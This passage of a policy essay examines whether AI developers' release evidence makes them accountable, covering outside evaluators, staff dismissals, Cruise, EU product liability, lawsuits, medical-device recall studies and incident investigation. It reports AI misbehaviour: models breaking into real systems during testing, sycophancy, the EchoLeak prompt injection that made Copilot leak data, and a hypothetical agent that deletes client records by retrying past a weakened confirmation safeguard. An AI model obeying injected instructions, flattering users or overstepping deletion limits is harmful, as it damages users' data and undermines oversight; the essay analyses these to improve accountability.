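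Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators disclose conflicts of interest and refuse payment that depends on the findings. They also suggest rotating staff so that evaluators don't grow too close to the people they assess. Even with these measures, evaluators would still depend on the company, which can decline to invite them again. A regulator could remove this dependence by choosing the evaluator and paying for the work with a levy on all large developers.

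Rotation also needs enough people. Keeping two evaluators at each of the six companies in the White House Accord at all times would take 12 people, or 24 with a second team to rotate in. That is few compared with the companies' own staff, but METR sent only one person to Anthropic. Judging whether alignment methods will keep working on stronger models also takes expertise close to that of a senior alignment researcher, and the developers want to hire the same people. For the next year or two, embedded teams will probably take staff away from pre-release testing. Shared contracts and methods would reduce the work a little, and steady demand should bring in more evaluators.

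Outside tests can also cause harm. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents, after a mistake in an outside organisation's test environment left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company's security work had overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, then resumed them after asking the testers to commit to precautions such as isolated environments with no internet access by default and live monitoring of every run.

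The pause was reasonable, and Anthropic briefly stopped its internal cybersecurity tests too. Still, it shows that a developer can stop outside testing whenever it sees a reason to. An agreement should state who can call a pause, how long it can last, and whether a release can go ahead before outside testing resumes.

### The staff who write the reports

At Larkfield, several engineers would know about the 100 missing runs, and an outside evaluator would find out if just one of them mentioned it. Employees see bad results before anyone else, so an outside check works much better when they can speak freely.

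In October 2026, two events at OpenAI raised doubts about this. David Robinson, who had led the safety reports for 12 of its launches, resigned after three and a half years. In an essay in *The Atlantic*, he argued that AI companies aren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch leaves too little room for care (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He blamed the culture rather than a missing rule. Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, reports that he repeated the criticism on NPR. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

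This is one person's judgement, but he was well placed to make it. If he is right, a system card can contain everything the law requires even if the people who produced it had too little time to look for problems.

OpenAI had also just dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), published in *Fortune*, presents both sides. OpenAI told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct that clearly violated its policies on handling information. It gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident. In a public statement quoted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026),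 OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the reason she was given was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had granted her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked for its removal when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of Astra to the press or doing anything wrong in their dealings with METR. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

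The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. The researchers gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told them, and at least one of the stated reasons was unrelated to METR. OpenAI may have good reasons for the dismissals that it can't publish without exposing private or sensitive information. The fear about METR has not visibly come true so far. METR published its exercise on OpenAI's monitoring two weeks after the letter, though the work may have taken place before the dismissals.

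The dismissals could weaken outside checks even if OpenAI was right about all three people. An employee who gets a question from METR now knows that a colleague says he lost his job over such conversations, but doesn't know which rule he is supposed to have broken, so the safest response is to say as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce this fear without discussing anyone's case by publishing the rules on what staff may tell an outside evaluator.

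Charnock and colleagues want assessment agreements to protect evaluators who report serious concerns. The employees who answer the evaluators' questions need similar protection. Larkfield's agreement could name the staff who may speak to the evaluators and list the few subjects they need permission to discuss. It could also require Larkfield to tell the evaluators whenever it removes one of those people during an assessment, so that the evaluators can ask why and report the answer.

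## Does release evidence make developers accountable?

Suppose outside evaluators find the 100 missing runs of Tern 2 and report them publicly. Larkfield could thank the evaluators, change nothing and keep selling the model. People would know more about the company, but nobody would have held it accountable.

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be an agency, a single person, the general public or even God (Bovens, 2005). The general public is a weak forum for a system card because it can't ask the developer follow-up questions or impose a fine.

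Transparency requires less than this. Larkfield was transparent when it published Tern's card, whether or not anyone read it. Responsibility concerns who had a duty or made a choice, so Larkfield's head of safety became responsible for the release by signing the decision, even if nobody ever asks why. (Responsibility and accountability are easy to confuse. Bovens (2007), in *New Forms of Accountability and EU-Governance*, points out that Dutch has separate words for them, but both come from the verb "to answer".) Liability is a legal duty to remedy a harm, and a company can often meet it by paying a settlement without explaining to the victim what happened.

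### The argument in four premises

The case for release evidence as a source of accountability needs all of these to be true:

1. The report makes claims definite enough to turn out false, and says who made them.
2. A forum can read the report.
3. The forum can test the claims.
4. A false claim or a broken promise has consequences for the developer.

Meeting one condition well doesn't make up for failing another. The case of Tern 2 meets the first three conditions but fails the fourth.

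### Claims that can turn out false

The statement "The risk is acceptable" can't turn out false. If criminals use Tern against six hospitals, Larkfield can reply that six was acceptable. Readers can later check a forecast that gives a number, dates and a rule for counting, such as "We expect attackers to get past the filter through the known hole about twice between June 2026 and June 2027, counting every case that our logs or the police confirm." If the head of safety signs the forecast, everyone knows whom to ask about it.

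Even a claim like that is hard to prove wrong on its own. If break-ins happen independently at an average of two a year, there is still a 14% chance of four or more in a given year, so four would prove little. Six or more would happen less than 2% of the time, so Larkfield would then need to explain the result. A company can blame bad luck if its only forecast turns out too low, but not if it makes 20 forecasts and sees more harm than it predicted in 15 of them.

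Real readiness reports rarely go this far. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe harm, and Meta's allowed the release of Muse Spark once the risk was "moderate or lower". Neither phrase includes a date for checking. The test scores in the same documents are definite enough, but they are results of past tests, not predictions about the following year.

Lawyers can use specific promises as evidence against a developer. On October 14, 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly for making unfounded claims that its products were safe. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the suits cite, as one example of a false appearance of safety, an unfulfilled pledge to spend more of the company's computing power on safety research. A court can check that pledge against the company's records, but it would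 have a much harder time checking a pledge to take safety seriously.

### A forum that can read and test

Few of the people who can read a system card can act as a forum that holds the developer to account. Regulators and courts come closest, because they can order a developer to produce documents and can punish it afterwards.

Enforcers still have to notice that something is wrong, which is easier for the European AI Office, which receives detailed Model Reports, than for California's attorney general.

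Outside evaluators can test some claims, but the developer usually controls their access. A court can order the developer to hand over transcripts and require the engineer who ran the tests to testify. But a court case normally starts years after the release, and only if somebody sues.

Readers can also check some claims by waiting. Once next year is over, they can check a forecast about it without special access if they have a reliable count of what happened, though the developer's logs may be the only source of that count.

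### What an incomplete account cost Cruise

In one case involving a driverless car, every part of the argument held, at least after a few weeks. On October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

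Cruise staff met officials the next day and played them a video of the crash, but didn't tell them about the dragging. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, later found that staff had meant to rely on the video to show the dragging, and that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it properly. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to the federal road safety regulator. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned about the dragging from another agency.

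| Forum | Date | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | October 2023 | Lost its permits to run driverless cars |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 penalty |
| Federal road safety regulator | September 2024 | $1.5 million penalty and extra reporting duties |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine, and an admission that it had filed a false report |

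The penalties total about $2.1 million, which is very little for a company that had cost General Motors billions. Losing the permits did Cruise far more damage. It stopped driverless operations across the country, its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and in December it cut about a quarter of its staff. A year later General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing cost and competition, so it's impossible to say how much the missing facts about the crash contributed to the collapse.

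Cruise's mistake was in its account of an accident rather than in pre-release evidence, but accountability works the same way for both. Cruise had to report the accident, the car had recorded what happened, and the state could take away a permit the company needed. Losing that permit was the one consequence that really hurt Cruise, and California has no equivalent for AI developers, who don't need a permit to release a model. The European Commission comes closer, since it can restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

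### A European victim who needs the test records

Victims can impose consequences too, if they can prove their case, which is about to become easier in the European Union. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products counts software as a product and covers products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. Victims have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

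Say Larkfield launches Tern 3 in Europe in January 2027. A criminal uses it to shut down a hospital's computers, and the delay in treatment injures a patient, who sues Larkfield.

She first has to offer enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, perhaps a police finding that the attacker used Tern 3. The court must then order Larkfield to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate, though the court can restrict who sees trade secrets. According to the directive's preamble, this evidence can include new documents that the company has to compile from what it holds. Larkfield might have to list every test of the filter in a table that the judge can follow.

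If Larkfield doesn't comply, the court presumes that Tern 3 was defective unless Larkfield shows otherwise. If Larkfield hands everything over and the case is still excessively difficult for the patient to prove, she only has to show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the model works inside.

Larkfield can't reduce what it owes the patient by blaming the criminal, because the directive rules this out where a defect and a third party both cause the damage. Nor can it rely on the sentence in its system card that disclosed a way around the filter, because a warning doesn't make an unsafe product safe. If it loosened the filter after release, it can't escape liability by arguing that Tern 3 was safe at launch, because it controls the updates.

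The directive still has large gaps. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, and damage to property or data that they don't use purely for work, so the hospital supplier in the October break-in would get nothing. The original Tern has been on sale since June, so it falls under the old 1985 law unless Larkfield substantially modifies it after the new law starts to apply. It is unclear whether a court would call a model defective because an expert criminal can get past its filter with several days' work. Member states also have to write the directive into national law. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on December 4 that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

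The most awkward gap is that a company has to disclose only the evidence it has. If Larkfield deleted its transcripts in the week after the release, or never ran the tests, it has nothing to hand over and hasn't refused to disclose anything. The European Union partly closes this gap by presuming that a product is defective if it lacks logging that the law requires. The logging requirement covers records of how a system operates, but probably not records of how the developer tested it. The patient has three years to sue after she learns of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and normally must sue within ten years of the product reaching the market. Operating logs kept for six months would be gone long before those ten years ended.

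A separate 2022 proposal on AI liability might have added to these rules, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. On October 22, 2026, members of the European Parliament argued over whether to bring back something like it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialists and Greens wanted a new law, while the centre-right's Arba Kokalari said the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook.

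### Raine v. OpenAI

American plaintiffs can already demand a company's internal documents once a lawsuit reaches discovery. On August 26, 2025, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI in California. Adam was 16 when he died by suicide that April, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Most of the case concerns how ChatGPT responded to him, but part of it challenges the release of GPT-4o, the model he was using. The claims below are allegations, and no court appears to have ruled on whether they are true.

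The family's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but that its chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the launch to May 13 after learning that Google would present a new model on May 14. It also alleges that OpenAI then squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time. For part of this, the family rely on press reports and on an unnamed employee, who said, "We basically failed at the process." Later suits repeat the charge, including *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) in nearly the same words, but the repetition is not further evidence for it.

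The family also used one of OpenAI's own system cards against it. By their account, the card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, suggests that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o with one harmful question at a time. GPT-4o scored 100% on the category covering instructions for self-harm. When OpenAI retested it in conversations of several turns, the score fell to 73.5%. The two tests may have differed in other ways, such as question difficulty, so conversation length may not explain the whole drop. Still, people do talk to ChatGPT at length, and a perfect score on isolated questions was little evidence of how GPT-4o would respond in long conversations.

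OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It argued in court that he had misused the product, had a history of mental health problems and had ignored suggestions to seek help, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's lawyers said ChatGPT had pointed him to support more than 100 times. They also accused the family of quoting selectively, and filed the full transcripts under seal. The family's lawyer said OpenAI had not responded to the claim that it rushed the launch.

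Even if the testing took only a week, the family would have to connect the short testing to what happened. A longer round of single questions might have produced another score of 100%. The later score is therefore important to their case, because it suggests that a different test, which OpenAI could perhaps have run in 2024, would have revealed a problem.

A dated test plan would settle much of the dispute over timing. If it showed that OpenAI started testing GPT-4o's safety in February, the allegation would be hard to sustain. If it showed that three months of planned tests were cut to a week in May, the family could support the allegation without relying on press reports.

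The number of cases against OpenAI has since grown to more than 50 as of September 2026, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*. California has combined many of them into one proceeding, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that families were still arguing their cases in San Francisco on December 1. Release evidence could also matter in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If OpenAI's pre-release records listed help with planning violence as a known risk, the plaintiff would quote them, though knowing about a general risk is different from knowing about one man's plan.

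### Publication without power

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford made the best-known case against relying on openness in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), which lists ten limits of transparency as a way to hold algorithms to account. One is that transparency may have no connection to power. If people see a company doing wrong and nothing changes, they may become more cynical. Another is that seeing a system's parts isn't the same as understanding how the system behaves, and a reader could finish a 319-page system card without that understanding.

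This is right about publication alone, and the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint fits it fairly well, since critics read the documents, raised a specific problem and got no public ruling. Power was missing in the Tern 2 case, but a forum may instead have power and lack the facts it needs to use it. California could have suspended Cruise's permits the day after the crash, but it did so three weeks later, once it knew about the dragging.

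Michael Power raised a different worry in *The Audit Society* (1997), after audits in Britain had spread from company accounts to hospitals and universities. Auditors can't check everything an organisation does, so they check the systems it uses to check itself. The organisation learns to produce whatever the auditors look at. A clean report then reassures everyone, even though the work itself may go largely unexamined.

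AI audits could easily end up this way. An auditor who compares Larkfield with its own framework will want a signed form for each commitment, and Larkfield will soon get very good at producing them. One remedy is to make auditors examine the work itself. They could repeat ten of Tern's 400 runs, chosen at random, and report any that came out differently. Regulators could also publish how often audits find a serious fault. If 100 audits in a row find none, either the companies are excellent or the auditors aren't looking hard enough, and it would be worth planting an error to find out which.

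Power's objection applies less to test results and forecasts than to audits of procedure, because people can check a forecast against events. If a developer forecasts two break-ins and six occur, the forecast was wrong, however thorough the paperwork.

### Reasons to write less

Companies probably care most about the objection that written evidence invites lawsuits. An email from an engineer who thinks the filter isn't ready helps the other side's lawyers, so a cautious company lawyer will tell staff to phone instead. Companies could draw a similar lesson about published results from the Raine case, where one of the family's best numbers came from OpenAI, which had tested an old model in a harder way and published the score.

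US courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a later repair to prove an earlier fault, because companies might otherwise put off repairs. Lawmakers could protect later tests in the same way, to encourage developers to keep the records that accountability needs. But a later test is often a victim's best evidence that the product was unsafe, so a broad protection would also make developers much less accountable.

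Records can also help the company that keeps them. OpenAI's main defence in Raine rests on transcripts. Under the new European directive, a maker can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is objective, so a company that never looked can't rely on its own ignorance, but one that tested thoroughly can offer its results as evidence. But records mostly help companies whose records look good, so a company that expects bad results still has a reason not to write them down.

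### Two companies, the same harm

Suppose Larkfield and Osmond sell equally capable hacking models with the same filter, and this time Osmond keeps its weights on its own servers. Larkfield publishes its forecast of two break-ins a year, each causing $1 million in losses. Osmond publishes nothing and keeps few records. Over the next year, criminals use each model for six break-ins, and victims lose $6 million per model.

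Larkfield's victims can quote its forecast to show that it knew about the hole and released the model anyway. They can also point out that the forecast number was wrong. Osmond's victims have very little to quote. If the law requires victims to prove carelessness, Larkfield might have a 50% chance of losing and Osmond 20%. The table shows what each company can expect to pay under different rules. The percentages behind it are invented, but the direction of each change should hold more widely.

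| Rule | Larkfield, which published | Osmond, which stayed silent | What silence saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims must prove carelessness | $3.0 million | $1.2 million | $1.8 million |
| Same, plus a $1 million fine for publishing nothing | $3.0 million | $2.2 million | $0.8 million |
| Same fine, and an honest forecast doesn't count as carelessness (Larkfield's chance of losing falls to 30%) | $1.8 million | $2.2 million | Nothing; it costs $0.4 million |
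| No fine, but courts presume carelessness if required records are missing (Osmond's chance of losing rises to 60%) | $3.0 million | $3.6 million | Nothing; it costs $0.6 million |
| Victims needn't prove carelessness (both have an 80% chance of losing) | $4.8 million | $4.8 million | Nothing |

In this example, a fine alone doesn't make silence unprofitable, even at California's maximum of $1 million for a violation. The fine works in the third row only because the law also protects an honest forecast, and only if the state reliably catches silent companies. If the state catches half of them, the fine costs Osmond $500,000 on average, and Osmond again comes out $100,000 ahead by staying silent.

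The presumption about missing records does more, because it treats Osmond's missing records as evidence against it. It only works if the law specifies in advance which records a developer must create and how long it must keep them. Otherwise Osmond can argue that it had no duty to create any. The European directive has such a presumption for required operating logs, but it is unclear whether it covers safety tests.

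Strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, puts the two companies in the same position in court. It improves safety more directly than it improves accountability, because it gives both companies a good reason to prevent break-ins, and so to test their models properly, but no reason to tell anyone the results.

The protection for honest forecasts needs a limit. A court should ask whether Larkfield's evidence supported the number at the time, not just whether the number turned out wrong. If Larkfield's own staff had estimated eight break-ins and it published two, it should lose the protection entirely. A court needs the internal estimate to tell an honest error from a case like this, so a company that wants the protection should have to keep a record of that estimate.

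The two companies also differ morally, in a way a court might miss. Larkfield's forecast was wrong, but a hospital could read it and decide to disconnect some machines, and other developers could learn from the mistake. Osmond's customers and victims had no chance to do either.

### Whether release evidence predicts failure

This would matter much less if release evidence were unrelated to how systems later perform. The closest data on this link come from medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes summaries of the evidence behind devices that use AI and keeps a database of recalls.

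Nearly all AI medical devices reach the US market through a route that doesn't require a new trial in people. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the recall database in November 2024. It used the FDA's summary of each device to record whether the maker had reported no clinical validation, a test on existing patient data, or a trial that followed new patients.

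Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, with 182 recall events between them. Most involved errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate reported for all devices cleared by the same route. Recalled devices with no reported validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with 1.9 for those tested on existing data and 2.0 for those with a trial.

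Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for company type, clearance year and medical specialty. If 4 in 100 devices with reported validation were recalled, that would mean about 10 in 100 of those without it. Devices made by publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall, an even stronger association.

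The study can't show that better evidence prevents failures. Careful companies may both run trials and build better devices, in which case forcing a careless company to run a trial wouldn't make its device as good. The adjustments also leave out how widely hospitals use each device. People have many more chances to notice a fault in a scanner used in 5,000 hospitals than in a scanner used in five, which might explain part of the result for large public companies. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm, because a company that looks hard for faults may recall more devices than one that ignores complaints.

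Lee and colleagues point out that they relied on publicly reported validation, missed software fixes that nobody labelled as recalls, and had little follow-up for devices cleared after 2022. The first limitation matters less here than it would to a doctor, because the question is whether *published* evidence is associated with fewer failures. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers. The same article cites a review that found that AI programs with strong results before approval often did worse in real clinics.

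A second study gives weaker support. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) followed 903 devices from authorisation until recall or the end of August 2024. Forty-three were recalled, after a median of 458 days. At any given time, devices with missing information about clinical studies had an estimated 1.39 times the recall rate of devices with published studies. The 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so the true rate could be slightly lower, the same or much higher. Ren, Fraser and Caiani conclude that missing information was associated with more recalls, which is a generous reading of this result. The two studies also cover many of the same devices, so they aren't independent tests of the idea.

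Evidence from after release was more strongly linked to recalls in that study. Devices flagged by a tool for monitoring products on the market had about 4.3 times the recall rate of unflagged devices, though this estimate is very uncertain too (1.01 to 13.10). Part of the link may be circular, since the same fault can lead to both a flag and a recall.

No comparable study of large language models appears to exist, and one would be hard to do. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 5% and 10%, researchers would need about 430 models with good release evidence and 430 without. The leading developers release far fewer. Researchers would also need an agreed definition of failure and something like the FDA's recall database from which to count failures.

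Researchers could learn more by checking individual claims. Developers would first have to write forecasts that include a number and a date. If 40 system cards each contained ten, researchers would have 400 predictions to compare with events. Forecasts in the same card would tend to be wrong together, so they would provide less evidence than 400 independent ones, but researchers would soon learn which developers' forecasts to trust.

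## What incident investigators need from release records

A year of forecasts can show that a developer keeps underestimating break-ins. After a particular incident, an investigator has six narrower questions and can answer only some of them from release records.

| Question | Release record that helps | What only operating logs can show |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Test transcripts with similar behaviour | What the system did that day, and in what order |
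| Which system did it? | Snapshot, settings and component versions at release | The versions and tools that handled this request |
| Why? | Test transcripts, including failed runs | What the model had read and written before it acted |
| Was it foreseeable? | Known weaknesses and test results | Complaints and near misses after release |
| Did the safeguards work as claimed? | Safeguard tests, and the argument that relied on them | Whether the safeguard was running, and whether it triggered |
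| Who knew? | The decision record, with objections | Who received warnings after release |

The first three questions depend mostly on logs, because a test in April can't show what an agent did in September. The last three depend more on release records, because notes written before the incident aren't affected by hindsight bias: people who know how something turned out tend to believe they could have seen it coming. *Complexity in simulation-based education* describes this bias as a robust effect that distorts judgements of foreseeability in accident investigations.

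In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. OpenAI later disclosed that some expert testers had thought the model "felt" slightly off. The company had no pre-release test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and it launched the update because users in a trial had liked it. An investigator who saw only the scores would miss the vague warning in the testers' comments. Whether that warning made the problem foreseeable is debatable, but investigators couldn't assess the question if OpenAI hadn't kept the comments.

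An investigator needs more than the model snapshot to establish which system was involved. Three changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made it worse for different users at different times in March and April 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* (2026) reports that the model's weights stayed the same throughout. A dated log of product changes would have given an investigator three possible causes to check.

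### Three groups of causes

Public incident databases rarely explain why an AI agent failed, because they rely on news stories and voluntary reports. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) try to improve on this with 487 public records from 2022 to 2026, labelled by mechanism where the evidence allows. A generative AI agent acted in 336 of them, and 81 of those (24%) involved actual harm. Kumar and colleagues warn that this share reflects what people publish, including many demonstrations by researchers, and doesn't measure how risky agents are in use.

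Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, start from the information an investigator would want. They borrow from aviation and other safety-critical fields, where investigators treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes, and they sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups:

| Group | What it includes | Information that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
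| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt, scaffolding (the code that connects a model to its tools) | Documentation, change logs, scaffolding logs |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools, the information available to the agent | User prompts, web pages and emails the agent read, tool permissions and errors |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | Written reasoning, responses and actions |

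The reasoning, responses and actions also help with the other two groups. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" to describe visible behaviour and don't assume that a model thinks like a person.

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal confidential data, without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. The public facts suggest three causes: the software around the model didn't filter the email, the attacker had put instructions in the inbox, and the model followed them. Nobody outside Microsoft can tell whether Copilot treated the instructions as the user's own, or identified them as someone else's and followed them anyway. Those two errors may need different fixes, and an investigator would need the logs and the model's written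 reasoning to tell them apart.

Documentation and change logs mainly help investigators identify system factors. An investigator who has only a system card could therefore miss the role of a malicious email or a broken tool.

Ezell and colleagues propose that an incident report should include the exact model and system version, settings such as the temperature, a link to the system card, basic facts about the tools, and logs with sensitive parts removed. Developers and deployers would keep more sensitive material for investigators who ask. This material would include complete inputs and outputs for every component, details of training and evaluation, a change log, and the state of each tool before, during and after the incident. For serious incidents, investigators should also get secure access to the same version of the system so they can re-run it.

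They suggest storing complete logs for a default period, and for longer if an investigation starts or the agent does risky work such as handling money. When they wrote, Anthropic kept organisations' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which the companies stored nothing, which could leave an investigator with nothing to examine.

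The framework is less useful for establishing who knew about a problem. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes ways to insure AI agents, uses the same three groups but also recommends that investigators study the chain of decisions inside the organisation, as aviation investigators do. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, recommend keeping risk registers, approvals and records of how staff escalated concerns. These are all still proposals, and Ezell and colleagues didn't test whether their framework helps investigators reach better answers.

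### Seven records to keep

These proposals, together with the six questions, suggest a fairly short list:

| Record | Reason to keep it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The snapshot and its settings | Investigators can re-run the system that acted | Storage, and the danger that someone steals the weights |
| Raw test transcripts as well as scores | Investigators can ask new questions about old tests | Some contain dangerous answers |
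| A timestamp for each action | It puts the actions of agents, people and other software in order | It can reveal a person's habits |
| Failed and discarded runs | They may contain an early version of the accident | Staff time to label them |
| Known weaknesses accepted at release | They show what the developer expected | A leak would help attackers |
| The decision record, with objections | It shows who knew and what they relied on | Staff may write less frankly |
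| A log that the system can't alter | An agent that deletes files could delete the evidence too | Separate storage full of customer data |

Saving storage space is a weak reason to delete test records. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes. Even if each of Tern's 400 test runs had produced 100 million tokens, the upper end of AISI's simulations, the text would take up only about 160 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Keeping test transcripts also poses little privacy risk, because the testers usually invent the customers.

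Operating logs are much harder to justify keeping because they contain real people's messages. Removing names helps, but Sidhu and colleagues point to research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymous data. Strict privacy rules can also hinder investigations. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic traced a drop in the quality of Claude's answers in August and early September 2025 to three infrastructure bugs. The software developer and blogger Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's admission that privacy controls had kept engineers from examining the conversations they needed to find the bugs.

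One reasonable compromise is to keep full conversations for 30 days and a list of actions for two years. For each action, the list would give the time, the version, the tool and the number of records affected, but no message text. A company would stop deleting the full logs as soon as anyone reported an incident.

Investigators need to act quickly because some evidence disappears almost immediately. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks nine kinds of evidence by how fast they decay. The working memory of the AI chips decays fastest, and a later request may overwrite it within moments. Next is the full text in the model's context window, which is usually lost when the request ends unless someone has logged it. Training data lasts longest, but normally only the developer has it. Investigators should start with the most short-lived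 evidence they can reach, even if more durable evidence looks more informative.

To protect the log, the developer should run the logging service outside the agent's permissions. The developer can also store each entry with a hash of that entry and the previous hash. If someone edits entry 40, every hash from there on stops matching. A person who controls the whole log could recompute all the hashes, so the developer should also send the latest hash to an outsider every hour. None of this helps if the agent uses a tool that doesn't write to the log.

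### An agent that deletes client records

On May 11, Larkfield releases Wren, a customer-service agent. Larkfield reports in the system card that Wren made no unauthorised deletions in 300 test runs, and says that Wren asks a person to confirm before deleting more than 50 client records. On September 8, Pell Travel, a company that uses Wren, finds that 1,900 client records are missing.

Suppose first that the investigator has only the public card and Pell's account. The confirmation step may have failed, someone at Pell may have clicked "yes", or an employee or hacker may have deleted the records without using Wren. The investigator can't say that the card was wrong, because 300 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 1%, and Wren handles thousands of requests a day. She tries the same kind of request 20 times on the current version and nothing goes wrong, but Larkfield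 updated Wren on September 10, so she may not be testing the system that Pell used. She can recommend little beyond backups in her report.

Now suppose she gets the full record:

| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Discarded test runs, April | The practice database timed out in nine runs. In four of them, Wren widened its search and tried again, until the confirmation step stopped it. |
| Decision record, May 8 | An engineer asks for more tests with a slow database. The head of product refuses, because the confirmation step will catch the problem. |
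| Change log, July 14 | After complaints about interruptions, the confirmation step counts each request separately instead of adding them up. |
| Operating log, September 8, 14:02 | A client asks Pell to remove a duplicate profile. Wren sends the deletion and gets a time-out message. |
| Operating log, September 8, 14:03 to 14:22 | Wren widens its search to everyone with a booking that year and sends 38 deletions of 50 records each. Each one times out. |

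Wren's written reasoning shows that it treated each time-out as a failed deletion and tried again. The database was slow but carried out every request, so each attempt removed another 50 clients. No request exceeded the limit, and nobody saw a confirmation message.

A model's written reasoning can be misleading, so the investigator checks this explanation by replaying the conversation on a copy of the database, with the September snapshot and settings. With the July confirmation step, Wren deletes more than 50 records in 14 of 20 runs when the database is slow, and never does at normal speed. When she restores the May version of the step and slows the database again, the step stops every attempt to delete more than 50 records. Because the model's answers vary, the replays can't prove exactly what happened on September 8, but they make the explanation much more likely.

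She can now reach conclusions she couldn't reach from the card alone. Wren deleted the records. Larkfield had seen this behaviour in April, and the head of product had accepted the weakness only because of the safeguard. The safeguard worked as described in May, but in July Larkfield disabled its most important function without realising it. The most useful fix may be a rule that nobody changes a safeguard without reading the decisions that depend on it.

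She also needs to explain why this happened in September and not before. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a protocol for this and applies it to 22 failures that automated monitoring had missed in one working agent. The protocol involves looking for what triggered each failure, what spread it, what hid it, and which harmless-looking conditions had come together for the first time. At Pell, the slow database triggered the failure and the July change let it spread. Pell's dashboard hid it by counting every timed-out deletion as a failure, so the total for the day was zero.

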